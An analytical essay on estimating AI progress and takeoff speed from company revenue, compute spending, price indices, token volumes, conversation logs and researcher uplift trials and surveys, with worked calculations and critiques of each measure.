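Some readers distrusted Anthropic's run rates because they came from Anthropic. Willison (2026) replied that the company had published them while raising money, so false figures would have been securities fraud, and that a prospectus would soon expose any false figures. Booked revenue has since supported the run rates. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reports that the run rate crossed $47 billion in May, and four times the booked revenue for that quarter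 is $46 billion.

An observation model can use both run rate and booked revenue if it compares the run rate with simulated revenue at one date, and booked revenue with simulated revenue summed over the period. Comparing the two figures can also show whether growth changed within a quarter. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. Steady growth at that pace would have produced a run rate of about $82 billion by the end of September, but the actual run rate was about $71 billion, so growth must have slowed during the quarter. OpenAI booked $10 billion, up about 50%, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Steady growth would have put its run rate at $49 billion, close to the $50 billion it told investors.

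### Gross, net and double-counted sales

Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer buys $100 of Anthropic's AI through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the platform's cut as an expense. This is called *gross* reporting. OpenAI uses *net* reporting for certain partners, recording only its own share. Business Standard reports that cloud partners keep about 16% of what Anthropic earns through them, and that those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. Net reporting would therefore lower Anthropic's total by about 8%. A person familiar with the company's finances gave a similar range of 6% to 10% in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

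A much larger discrepancy appeared in autumn 2026. News outlets reported in September that OpenAI's run rate was around $70 billion, then corrected the figure to $50 billion in October. According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, investors instead added 70% growth to an old base of $40 billion.

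The first explanation works only if OpenAI's partners keep a far larger cut than Anthropic's do. At a 16% cut, the extra $20 billion would require $125 billion of partner sales, well above OpenAI's revenue. Whichever explanation is right, a modeller who kept the $70 billion figure for September and entered $50 billion for November would conclude that OpenAI's revenue had fallen by almost 30%.

Adding more companies to the total can count the same spending twice. Suppose a software firm charges $100 for a coding assistant and pays Anthropic $60 for the model inside it. The two firms' revenues sum to $160, but users spent $100. Leaving out the software firm gives $60, which is too low. An estimate by the research publisher Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, removes this double counting and puts the whole generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026.

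### The observation equation

The first link runs from capability to value. Let Z stand for effective compute, and let V be the value AI would create in a year if everyone who could benefit used it as much as they wanted. A simple assumption is

V = v × Z^γ

where v is a constant and γ (gamma) is the elasticity of value to effective compute. At γ = 0.5, quadrupling effective compute doubles the potential value.

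Only part of this value becomes revenue:

revenue = V × a × k × u

Here a is adoption, the share of the potential value that people have got round to using. The factor u is the share of the resulting demand that the companies have enough chips to serve, and k is the share of the value delivered that sellers collect as payment, which depends on price and competition. The last step adds the accounting:

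recorded revenue = revenue × b × e^ε

The factor b corrects for the reporting method. If net reporting is the standard, b is about 1.09 for Anthropic. The random error ε covers accidents, vague dates and unusual months. An ε of 0.1 means the recorded figure is about 10% too high.

The equation has many more unknowns than the record has columns, and the modeller's assumption about one of them can change the others a great deal. Combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025. Kwa's estimate for January 2026 has effective compute growing 13-fold a year. If that rate also held through 2025, and k, u and b stayed constant, the value of γ depends entirely on how much adoption grew:

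| Growth in adoption, 2025 | Growth in potential value | γ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7-fold | 0.60 |
| 2-fold | 2.35-fold | 0.33 |
| 4-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.06 |

The value of γ matters when the modeller uses the equation in reverse, to infer effective compute from revenue. Suppose revenue triples the next year while adoption stays the same. Effective compute must then have grown about 6-fold if γ is 0.60, but 27-fold if γ is 0.33.

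### Which way each factor biases the inference

A modeller who ignores rising adoption will mistake revenue growth from wider use for growth from improved capability. At Anthropic, the number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Existing customers also increased their spending about ninefold. Total revenue over twelve months rose 13-fold, so if the ninefold figure covers all existing customers, they account for roughly 70% of the new total. Their higher spending doesn't necessarily mean the product became more useful, because a bank that extends a coding tool from one team to nine may spend nine times as much even if the tool is no better than before.

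Slow adoption causes the opposite error, making revenue-based estimates of the level of capability too low. A model's ability to do a new kind of work earns nothing until customers have tried it, come to trust it and reorganised around it.

Falling prices also make revenue growth understate progress. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. Without the cuts, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Separate records of prices and token volumes can help correct for this.

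Competition reduces the share of value that sellers keep, so industry revenue understates capability when rivals offer similar models cheaply. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that some open-source models are as good "without the price tag". A customer who switches to one of them may get the same work done while industry revenue falls. A single company's revenue can either understate or overstate the capability of its models. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. OpenAI gained revenue from this without improving its models.

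OpenAI's autumn sales are hard to interpret for the same reason. They surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled, and people familiar with the matter largely blamed the poor reception of its next model, GPT-6.2. Customers compare a new model with what rivals are selling at the time, so a company can improve its models without increasing its sales.

When compute is short, AI companies earn less than customers are willing to spend. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, which suggests that its regular supply could not meet demand. When new data centres ease a shortage, revenue jumps, and a modeller without data on supply will overestimate how much the AI models improved.

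Some revenue has little to do with usefulness. ChatGPT's advertising business reached $3 billion a year in 2026, and advertisers pay for users' attention, however useful the answers are. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of that year came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. If Anthropic cut those customers off, its revenue would fall with no change in its models' capability.

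### Extrapolating to the size of the world economy

The AI Futures Project's extrapolation from December 2025 skips the observation equation. For frontier AI companies' revenue to rise from $20 billion to $100 trillion, it has to grow 5,000-fold. At 4.1-fold growth a year, this takes

ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 6.0 years

which gives the end of 2031.

The main assumption is that growth stays at 4.1-fold while the companies become thousands of times larger. In the observation equation, a, k and u are shares, so none can exceed one. If customers have adopted a tenth of what AI could already do for them, full adoption would multiply revenue by 10, and the remaining factor of 500 would have to come from more capable AI, a larger share for the sellers or the end of chip shortages. The calculation also compares two different quantities, because GDP counts only the value each firm adds, whereas an AI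 company's revenue includes money it passes on to chip makers and power companies.

The trend predicted about $65 billion for the end of October 2026, and the actual total was about $131 billion, twice as much. Most of the gap comes from the starting point. You and Bye put the combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026, half as much again as the $20 billion in the extrapolation, and growth above the trend accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.35. Doubling the level changes the answer surprisingly little, because at 4.1-fold growth it saves only six months. The growth rate matters far more:

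| Annual growth from October 2026 | Years to $100 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.6 | Mid-2036 |
| 3-fold | 6.0 | Late 2032 |
| 4.1-fold | 4.7 | Mid-2031 |
| 5.9-fold, the average for January to October 2026 | 3.7 | Mid-2030 |

Investors' expectations are near the top of this table. The German stock market article *Anthropic Aktie* gives analysts' consensus for Anthropic's booked revenue as $54.6 billion in 2026 and $126.9 billion in 2027, a 2.3-fold increase. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. However, such expectations have been too low before. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had projected growth of fourfold or less for 2026, but its run rate had grown ninefold by the end of October.

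### The dispute over its worth

People who take the extrapolation seriously note that this growth is unusual. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely double it in a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic have done so repeatedly. A typical start-up finds one successful product, sells it to everyone who wants it and then slows down. To keep growing several-fold at $100 billion in revenue, a company has to keep finding new things that customers will pay for. On this view, AI companies manage this because each generation of models can do work that the last one could not. Revenue is also harder to game than a benchmark, since customers are spending their own money.

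The AI Futures Project trusts revenue extrapolation less than a model of capability. Every earlier technology sector that grew this fast has levelled off, and revenue trends change often enough that the group would rather predict what drives them. The forecast also depends on whose revenue a forecaster extrapolates, because a chip maker such as Nvidia grows at a different rate from a company that sells finished AI services.

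The observation equation also supports the group's objection that no level of revenue marks the arrival of human-level AI. If competition pushed prices down to the cost of running the chips, AI that could do every job might earn less than a weaker system sold by a monopolist. Defenders reply that revenue close to world GDP would be a fairly clear sign, and that benchmarks have the same weakness, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder.

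You and Bye trace much of the disagreement to whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption, or whether a single wave is spreading through the economy and will eventually run out. They cite ChatGPT as a precedent for a temporary surge. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. The 2026 surge may have a similar cause, since coding agents seem to have become good enough for wide use around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, growth should slow unless AI crosses another capability threshold, perhaps by automating office work outside programming.

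Revenue data are a weak test of these two views until the wave is well advanced. A market that starts out growing 4.1-fold a year and follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of $1 trillion would still be growing 3.4-fold at $131 billion, and the monthly figures are too noisy to show the difference. Growth would fall to twofold only at $500 billion. With a ceiling of $300 billion, growth at $131 billion would already be down to 2.2-fold, close to the rate since August. But three months of slower growth are too few to establish such a ceiling, especially since a chip shortage or a badly received model could cause the same slowdown.

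Revenue provides firmer evidence of the minimum that AI is worth. Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic more than $10 billion a month, and apart from accidental and experimental spending, they presumably expect at least that much benefit. You and Bye argue that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because adoption would continue. This makes the minimum more secure, but it also means that revenue could rise for a year without any progress in capability.

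### An early estimate of a growth parameter

In April 2022, before most of this revenue existed, one forecaster tried to derive the speed of takeoff from AI revenue and investment, in an online essay on hyperbolic takeoff. *Hyperbolic* growth accelerates as the growing quantity gets larger, and in the equations it reaches infinity at a finite date. While people still do the research, the essay's model is

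dx/dt = r × f^(1+B)

x is the yearly output of AI systems and f is spending on improving them, both as shares of world output. Once AI can replace the researchers, its output is added to that spending, so x + f replaces f. The exponent B sets how strongly growth accelerates, and r sets the pace.

The essay took B = 0.5 from a fit to the history of world output. To find r, it used AI revenue of $50 billion in 2021 and an assumed $60 billion in 2022, and investment of about $100 billion. With world output at about $100 trillion, x had risen by 0.0001 in a year while f was 0.001, so

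r = 0.0001 / 0.001^1.5 ≈ 3

If AI then took over with resources equal to all of world output, growth would become infinite after 1/(B × r) years, or about eight months. The essay's simulations, which allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, including how much of world output would go into AI, gave a median of three months. A quarter of them came out below one month and a quarter above a year.

This method treats revenue as the entire output of AI, which amounts to setting a, k and u in the observation equation to one. Its revenue figures are also outdated. They covered a broad category of AI software that was growing by 14% a year, while the language models that later drove the market earned almost nothing. OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was reportedly $28 million. The essay cited a forecast that the GPT models would earn $1 billion over four or five years, but by 2023 OpenAI was earning at a rate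 of $1 billion a year.

Narrower inputs give very different answers. The essay put spending on training large models in 2021 at between $1 billion and $10 billion, and a commenter objected that even this was far too high. With that range as investment and OpenAI's $28 million as the rise in revenue, the same formula gives an r between 0.3 and 9, which changes the eight-month figure to between three months and seven years.

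## Linking compute, prices and usage logs to AI output

Revenue records miss AI that people use for free, such as basic chatbots and the summaries in search results. Estimates based on computing use include it, because producing an answer uses electricity and chip time whether or not anyone pays. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses this approach to estimate how much AI the United States produces each year. It estimates that spending on AI computing grew 2.4-fold in 2025, while output adjusted for quality grew 24-fold. Most of that difference depends on how the paper measures prices.

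### From electricity to compute

Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of how much electricity American AI data centres use. They use each chip's rated power and the mix of chips in use to work out how many hours each type of chip ran. An H100, a common Nvidia chip, has a rated power of 700 watts, so 7 gigawatt-hours would run H100s for a total of 10 million hours, ignoring cooling and other equipment. At $2 an hour, renting them for that long would cost $20 million. They add up these rental values across all chip types to get total spending, and add up the chips' processing power to get physical compute, which they express in H100-equivalents.

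| Year | Compute spending | Physical compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 million |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 million |

Physical compute grew by about 213% a year, or 3.1-fold. Spending grew more slowly, so the average cost of a unit of compute fell by about 23% a year. All of this fall comes from newer chips that do more work per dollar, because Korinek and McKelvey assume that the rent for a given type of chip never changes. If a shortage pushed rents up, their spending figures would be too low.

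The electricity projections date from 2024, so the 2025 figures are based on a forecast. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from chip sales, which shows worldwide spending growing tenfold over the two years, compared with sixfold in the United States. They consider the two methods consistent after accounting for the difference in geographic coverage. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is close to the American figure for physical compute.

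A modeller could use these figures to check the compute series in Kwa's model, which grows 2.6-fold a year. H100-equivalents may be the wrong unit for other purposes. Korinek and McKelvey count arithmetic operations and acknowledge that this leaves out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips, both of which are important for *inference* (running a finished model to answer requests). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth in agent capacity is the better guide to how many of GATE's digital workers the chips could support.

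### The price of a fixed level of performance

AI companies charge software developers by the *token*, a fragment of a word. The average price per token is a poor measure of AI progress. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the average price customers paid stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models as prices fell.

A fixed-performance price index instead tracks the price of matching a given benchmark score. In Epoch AI's price data, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens. The price of GPT-4's performance therefore fell at least 300-fold in 21 months.

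Korinek and McKelvey build their index from data that Demirer and colleagues collected on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. They sort models into tiers by benchmark performance, find the cheapest model in each tier and link the monthly price changes into a single series. A new tier joins the index a month after it appears, so the launch of an expensive model does not raise the index. By this measure, the price per token fell about 97% (35-fold) a year. Responses to benchmark questions became 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a complete answer fell 94% (16-fold) a year.

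Other researchers find slower declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the full cost of running each benchmark, which already includes the cost of longer answers. They then fitted

log(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time

where the logit function stretches scores near 0% and 100%, and b₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. For the best-value models between April 2024 and November 2025, cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate depended heavily on the level of performance. On science questions, it was 31-fold for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI's own estimates for token prices run from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

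*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, so they fall only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year, respectively. If the models within each tier also improved, the price of a fixed level of performance fell faster than these figures show.

Korinek and McKelvey's index tracks the price of the cheapest model in each tier, but most customers buy other models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models, which any company can host, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark results. Yet the open-source models consistently accounted for less than 30% of tokens. The index gives the right rate of price decline for customers who buy other models only if the price gap between cheap and popular models stays constant.

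The adjustment for longer answers may also go in the wrong direction. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's research, compares two OpenAI models on the same university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million. Average responses have grown longer partly because newer models reason at greater length to reach higher scores. An index at fixed performance should use the length needed to reach a fixed score, which fell by almost 90% in this comparison. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but the result gives reason to doubt the 2.2-fold correction.

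### Recomputing 2025

Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies divide compute equally between serving users and research, which includes training. For serving, they divide the growth in spending by the change in the price of an answer. For research, they multiply the growth in physical compute by an outside estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient, about 2.83-fold a year. The 2025 calculation is

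serving: 2.42 × 15.9 = 38.5

research: 3.14 × 2.83 = 8.9

total: (38.5 + 8.9) / 2 = 23.7

The total is their published growth rate of about 2,270%. The next table repeats the calculation with other price declines and other splits.

| Annual fall in the price of an answer | 30% of compute serves users | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (low end of Gundlach and colleagues) | 10-fold | 10-fold | 11-fold |
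| 10-fold (high end of Gundlach and colleagues) | 13-fold | 17-fold | 20-fold |
| 16-fold (Korinek and McKelvey) | 18-fold | 24-fold | 30-fold |
| 35-fold (without the correction for length) | 32-fold | 47-fold | 62-fold |

With an even split, the result ranges from 10-fold to 47-fold depending on the price index. The split has less effect, and almost none when prices fall 5-fold, because serving and research output then grow at similar rates. The averaging formula also matters, because a simple average gives a lot of weight to whichever part grew faster. A Fisher index, which Korinek and McKelvey use for a related measure, would give about 18-fold for their inputs.

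To use the price index in a takeoff model, a modeller has to separate algorithmic efficiency from the other causes of falling prices:

price of an answer = markup × cost of a unit of compute / answers per unit of compute

In 2025 the price fell 15.9-fold and the price of compute fell 1.3-fold. The remaining factor of 12.3 must come from more efficient algorithms or smaller markups. It is far larger than the 2.83-fold gain that Korinek and McKelvey use for research, and larger than the fivefold growth in Kwa's model. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the gain from algorithms by looking only at open models, where competition should keep markups low, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They estimated a gain of about 3-fold a year.

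GATE uses a single software efficiency term for both training and serving. That term can't grow both 12-fold and 3-fold in the same year, so a modeller would have to add a separate term for serving or ignore one of the records.

Markups can also distort the output estimate. Korinek and McKelvey measure spending by what the chips cost, but they measure prices by what customers pay. This works only if markups are stable. If companies cut their prices from 2 times their costs to 1.5 times within a year, true output growth would be a quarter lower than the estimate.

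Even a perfect index of this kind would not measure economic value. Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as a separate country that imports electricity and labour. It rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025 at current prices. At 2023 prices, the 2025 figure was $31 trillion, about the size of the whole American economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. Customers use the extra output because it is cheap, and much of it goes to tasks that were not worth the old price. Korinek and McKelvey also warn that the link between benchmark scores and usefulness is uncertain. Quality-adjusted output is therefore better evidence about productive capacity than about the value term in the revenue equation.

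### How companies divide their compute

Korinek and McKelvey chose the even split from anecdotal evidence and say that better data would be very valuable. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI support the split for 2025 but not for 2024. They put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at about $5 billion for research and training and $1.8 billion for serving users, so serving took 26%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the division was roughly even by 2025.

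The 2024 figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include a projection for the last quarter. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. If Microsoft had spent as much on this as OpenAI spent on serving, the combined share for serving would have been 42%.

Changing how compute is split between serving and research has little effect on Korinek and McKelvey's total, but a large effect on the inputs to a takeoff model. Suppose the whole country had raised the share used for serving from 26% to 50% in 2025, as OpenAI apparently did. Serving output would have grown 73-fold instead of 39-fold, and research output 6-fold instead of 9-fold. Weighted by 2024 spending, total output would still have grown 24-fold, but physical compute for research would have grown 2.1-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

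This difference could reverse a conclusion about takeoff. In steady growth, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If compute were the only research input and efficiency grew 2.83-fold a year, an unchanging split would give

λ/β = ln(2.83) / ln(3.14) = 0.9

and the shifting split would give

λ/β = ln(2.83) / ln(2.13) = 1.4

With fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips, progress slows in the first case and accelerates in the second. Neither number is a serious estimate, because human researchers also matter and a single year in which the shares change does not represent steady growth. Still, a modeller who assumes an even split in every year could predict that progress slows when it would accelerate, or the reverse.

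"Research" is also too broad a category for some models. In Davidson's model and GATE, the size of the largest training run determines what AI can automate, but most research compute goes elsewhere. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The AI Futures Model needs a figure for the compute used in experiments. Denain and Wu add that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

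OpenAI may also not be representative of the country as a whole. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI total 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Korinek and McKelvey's figure for the United States in that year is 10.7 million. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

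Revenue provides a rough check on the serving half. Korinek and McKelvey add 50% to the cost of serving compute and arrive at $164 billion of AI services in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $30 billion at the end of that year. Free services and other companies' products explain part of the gap, but a gap would also appear if chips spent less time serving users than they assume.

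### Why token counts can rise without better AI

Several companies publish how many tokens their systems process. The total is a product of three quantities:

tokens = users × tasks per user × tokens per task

Compute, prices and usage can all grow while the models stay the same. Google's platforms process about 1.2 billion tokens a second, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which also cites an estimate of 5 billion a second for all providers. Both figures have been growing about tenfold a year. Much of Google's volume probably comes from the AI summaries in its search results, which add to the count whether or not the person searching wanted a summary.

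The number of tokens per task depends on how software uses a model. Most published totals include both input, the text a model reads, and output, the text it writes. An agent that reads 25,000 tokens of background and writes 1,000 adds 26,000 to the total. If a new version of the software supplies 128,000 tokens of background, the agent adds 129,000 for the same amount of output, about five times as many. At Meta, 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or more than 20 million per person per day. Epoch AI estimates that about 1 million of each person's daily tokens were output.

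Price cuts increase token counts too. Using daily price differences between companies hosting the same model, Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 1% price cut raised token use by slightly more than 1%. Some of that increase presumably came from customers switching hosts, so the effect on the whole market should be smaller. Still, a large price cut could sharply increase token use with no change in the models.

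A better model may even reduce the token count. A company that switched from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 for the mathematics problems described earlier would have used 88% fewer tokens to get the same score.

Token counts are more informative when compared with data on supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity, for a model of fixed size, grows about 3.4-fold a year. If token use grows tenfold in a year, the average token must use about a third as much capacity as before, unless companies had idle chips or moved some from research. Smaller models and more efficient software could both produce that result. The comparison therefore helps to estimate how much capacity each token uses, but provides little information about how difficult the tasks were.

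Shortages can hold token counts down, just as they hold down revenue. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly use on OpenRouter quadrupled between January and March 2026, and that Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours.

OpenRouter's records are more useful for studying which models people choose. They break tokens down by model, date and, for a sample of requests, type of work. They leave out people who use chatbots directly and companies that buy straight from a provider, and they overrepresent start-ups and programmers. The marketplace handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, compared with an estimated 40 quadrillion a quarter across all providers.

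Within this narrow group, customers moved to better models. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a blog post by asator, quotes a later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, in which the token-weighted median benchmark index of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Comparing that median with the index of the best model available at each date would help estimate the delay between developing AI and using it, which Davidson's model leaves out.

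### Conversation logs and adoption surveys

Logs of conversations show what people use AI for. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) samples conversations with its model Claude, labels what each one produced, and reports chat and business use separately. For the January edition, Anthropic had Claude rate anonymised transcripts on five new measures: the skills involved, the complexity of the task, how independently Claude worked, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal use.

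The business data cover only customers who connect their software directly to Anthropic. They leave out customers who reach Claude through cloud platforms, which brought in half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. They also leave out users of rival systems, a limitation that OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT share, as Demirer and colleagues point out. Because each company analyses only its own customers, it is hard to compare providers or add up total use.

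The complexity and success ratings could help to rank tasks by how hard they are to automate, as GATE requires. Calculating the automated share of those tasks also requires the number done without AI, which no AI company's logs contain. For example, if Claude helped to write 10,000 contracts in a month, the share would depend on how many contracts people wrote without AI.

Success rates also depend on what users choose to attempt. Suppose Claude succeeds at 70% of requests in January. By June it has improved, but users have started giving it harder work, so it still succeeds 70% of the time. The success rate would not reflect the improvement. The complexity rating should rise, but Claude assigns that rating itself, so a new version might rate the same conversation differently. Anthropic could separate changes in task difficulty from changes in grading by having one fixed model rate both old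 and new conversations.

Adoption surveys cover customers of all providers. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI, and a quarter say they have, according to figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) consider the survey an early and representative signal, but note that it does not measure how intensively firms use AI. A shop that drafts one advertisement with AI counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. Larger firms generally report more use, so more than a quarter of employees should work at a firm that uses AI.

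Gallup surveys employees instead of firms. Its report *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, while 16% used it daily. Measured adoption is therefore about three times as high when it includes occasional users as when it counts only daily users.

Both surveys could constrain the adoption term in the revenue equation. The number of American firms using AI can grow at most fourfold, and the number of daily users at work about sixfold. Any further growth in American business use would have to come from heavier use by each firm or worker. Surveys of employees could miss much of that growth, since agents that a company's software starts automatically may do a lot of work that no employee reports as AI use.

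## Linking AI use inside laboratories to research automation

Records of how AI companies use their own models are closer to the quantities in a takeoff model than sales figures are. A coding agent that helps an OpenAI researcher immediately changes research effort, the R in the research growth equation, while selling AI to a bank affects AI research only by paying for chips and staff. These records also don't depend on customers' budgets or rivals' prices. Companies can count code, tokens and finished tasks, and ask staff how much AI helps, but these measure the pace of algorithmic progress only indirectly.

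### From uplift to an automated share

*Uplift* is the factor by which access to AI raises the output or speed of human workers. If AI instantly does tasks that used to fill a share f of a researcher's time, only 1 − f of that time remains, so

uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

f = 1 − 1 / uplift

Kwa's range of 1.33 to 2 for January 2026 comes from this formula, where f is a share of working time. That share can differ greatly from the share of tasks or of lines of code.

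The formula also turns Kwa's automation curve into something researchers can measure. Since f/(1 − f) equals uplift minus one, the curve becomes

uplift − 1 = (C × S / E)^v

where C × S is effective compute and E is the level at which AI can automate half of the research. Two measurements of uplift at different dates, together with the growth of effective compute between them, therefore give an estimate of v. METR lists repeated uplift studies among the ways to estimate this parameter.

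AI work is rarely free of human time. If people spend a fraction c of the old time on instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking the results, then

uplift = 1 / (1 − f + c × f)

With f at 0.5 and c at 0.25, uplift is 1.6 instead of 2. A modeller who put 1.6 into the simple formula would conclude that AI had automated 37.5% of the work, not 50%. If c is greater than one, AI slows people down, which the simple formula rules out. Checking already matters in practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck as staff produce more of it.

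Faster researchers may still have to wait for chips. If experiments take up half of a project's calendar time, doing the human work four times as fast speeds up the project by only 1.6 times, and no amount of help could more than double its speed. Researchers can fill some of the wait with other projects, so the actual slowdown is hard to calculate. Estimates of the labour uplift that would double the overall pace of AI progress vary widely. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a guess of about 5 times and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Model at about 8. Anthropic's estimate, which the post disputes, was about ten times the uplift it had observed, or roughly 40. Kwa's exponent of about 0.2 implies about 32 for software progress.

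Part of the disagreement is about what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's figure refers to researchers who each work faster. Adding researchers, or agents working in parallel, helps less because they duplicate work and some steps have to happen in order.

AI also changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher who works 160 hours a month spends 120 hours on her usual work, unaided, and 40 hours using AI to build dashboards that would have taken 360 hours by hand. Without AI, everything she did that month would have taken 480 hours, so she could truthfully report that she was three times as fast. But she would never have spent 360 hours on dashboards. If they are worth as much to her team as 80 hours of her usual work, her month's work is worth only 1.25 times as much as it would have been without AI.

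Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic includes the fixes among work that would not otherwise have happened, so counting those four years as time saved would greatly overstate how much faster the company's research was moving.

### Trials

A randomized trial can measure AI's effect on work without asking people to imagine working without it. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks on projects they were already working on (Fortune, 2025). A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which corresponds to an uplift of 0.84. The trial used the tools of February to June 2025, so its main result is now out of date.

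METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These cuts correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because the developers who valued AI most avoided the experiment. Some refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

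For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would cut the time for seven of them by 10% and for the other three by 80%, so the total would fall from 20 hours to 13.8, an uplift of 1.45. If the developer kept those three out of the trial, the researchers would measure an uplift of 1.11.

Agents also make time savings harder to measure, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily report how long either task took. METR (2026) tried to avoid this problem by estimating time savings from transcripts of coding sessions. For seven of its technical staff in January 2026, the estimated time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 on tasks done with the agent. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on uplift, since it covers only the tasks people chose to give to AI.

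### Surveys

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was a factor of 3. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2, which suggests that the dashboard effect is common.

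Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

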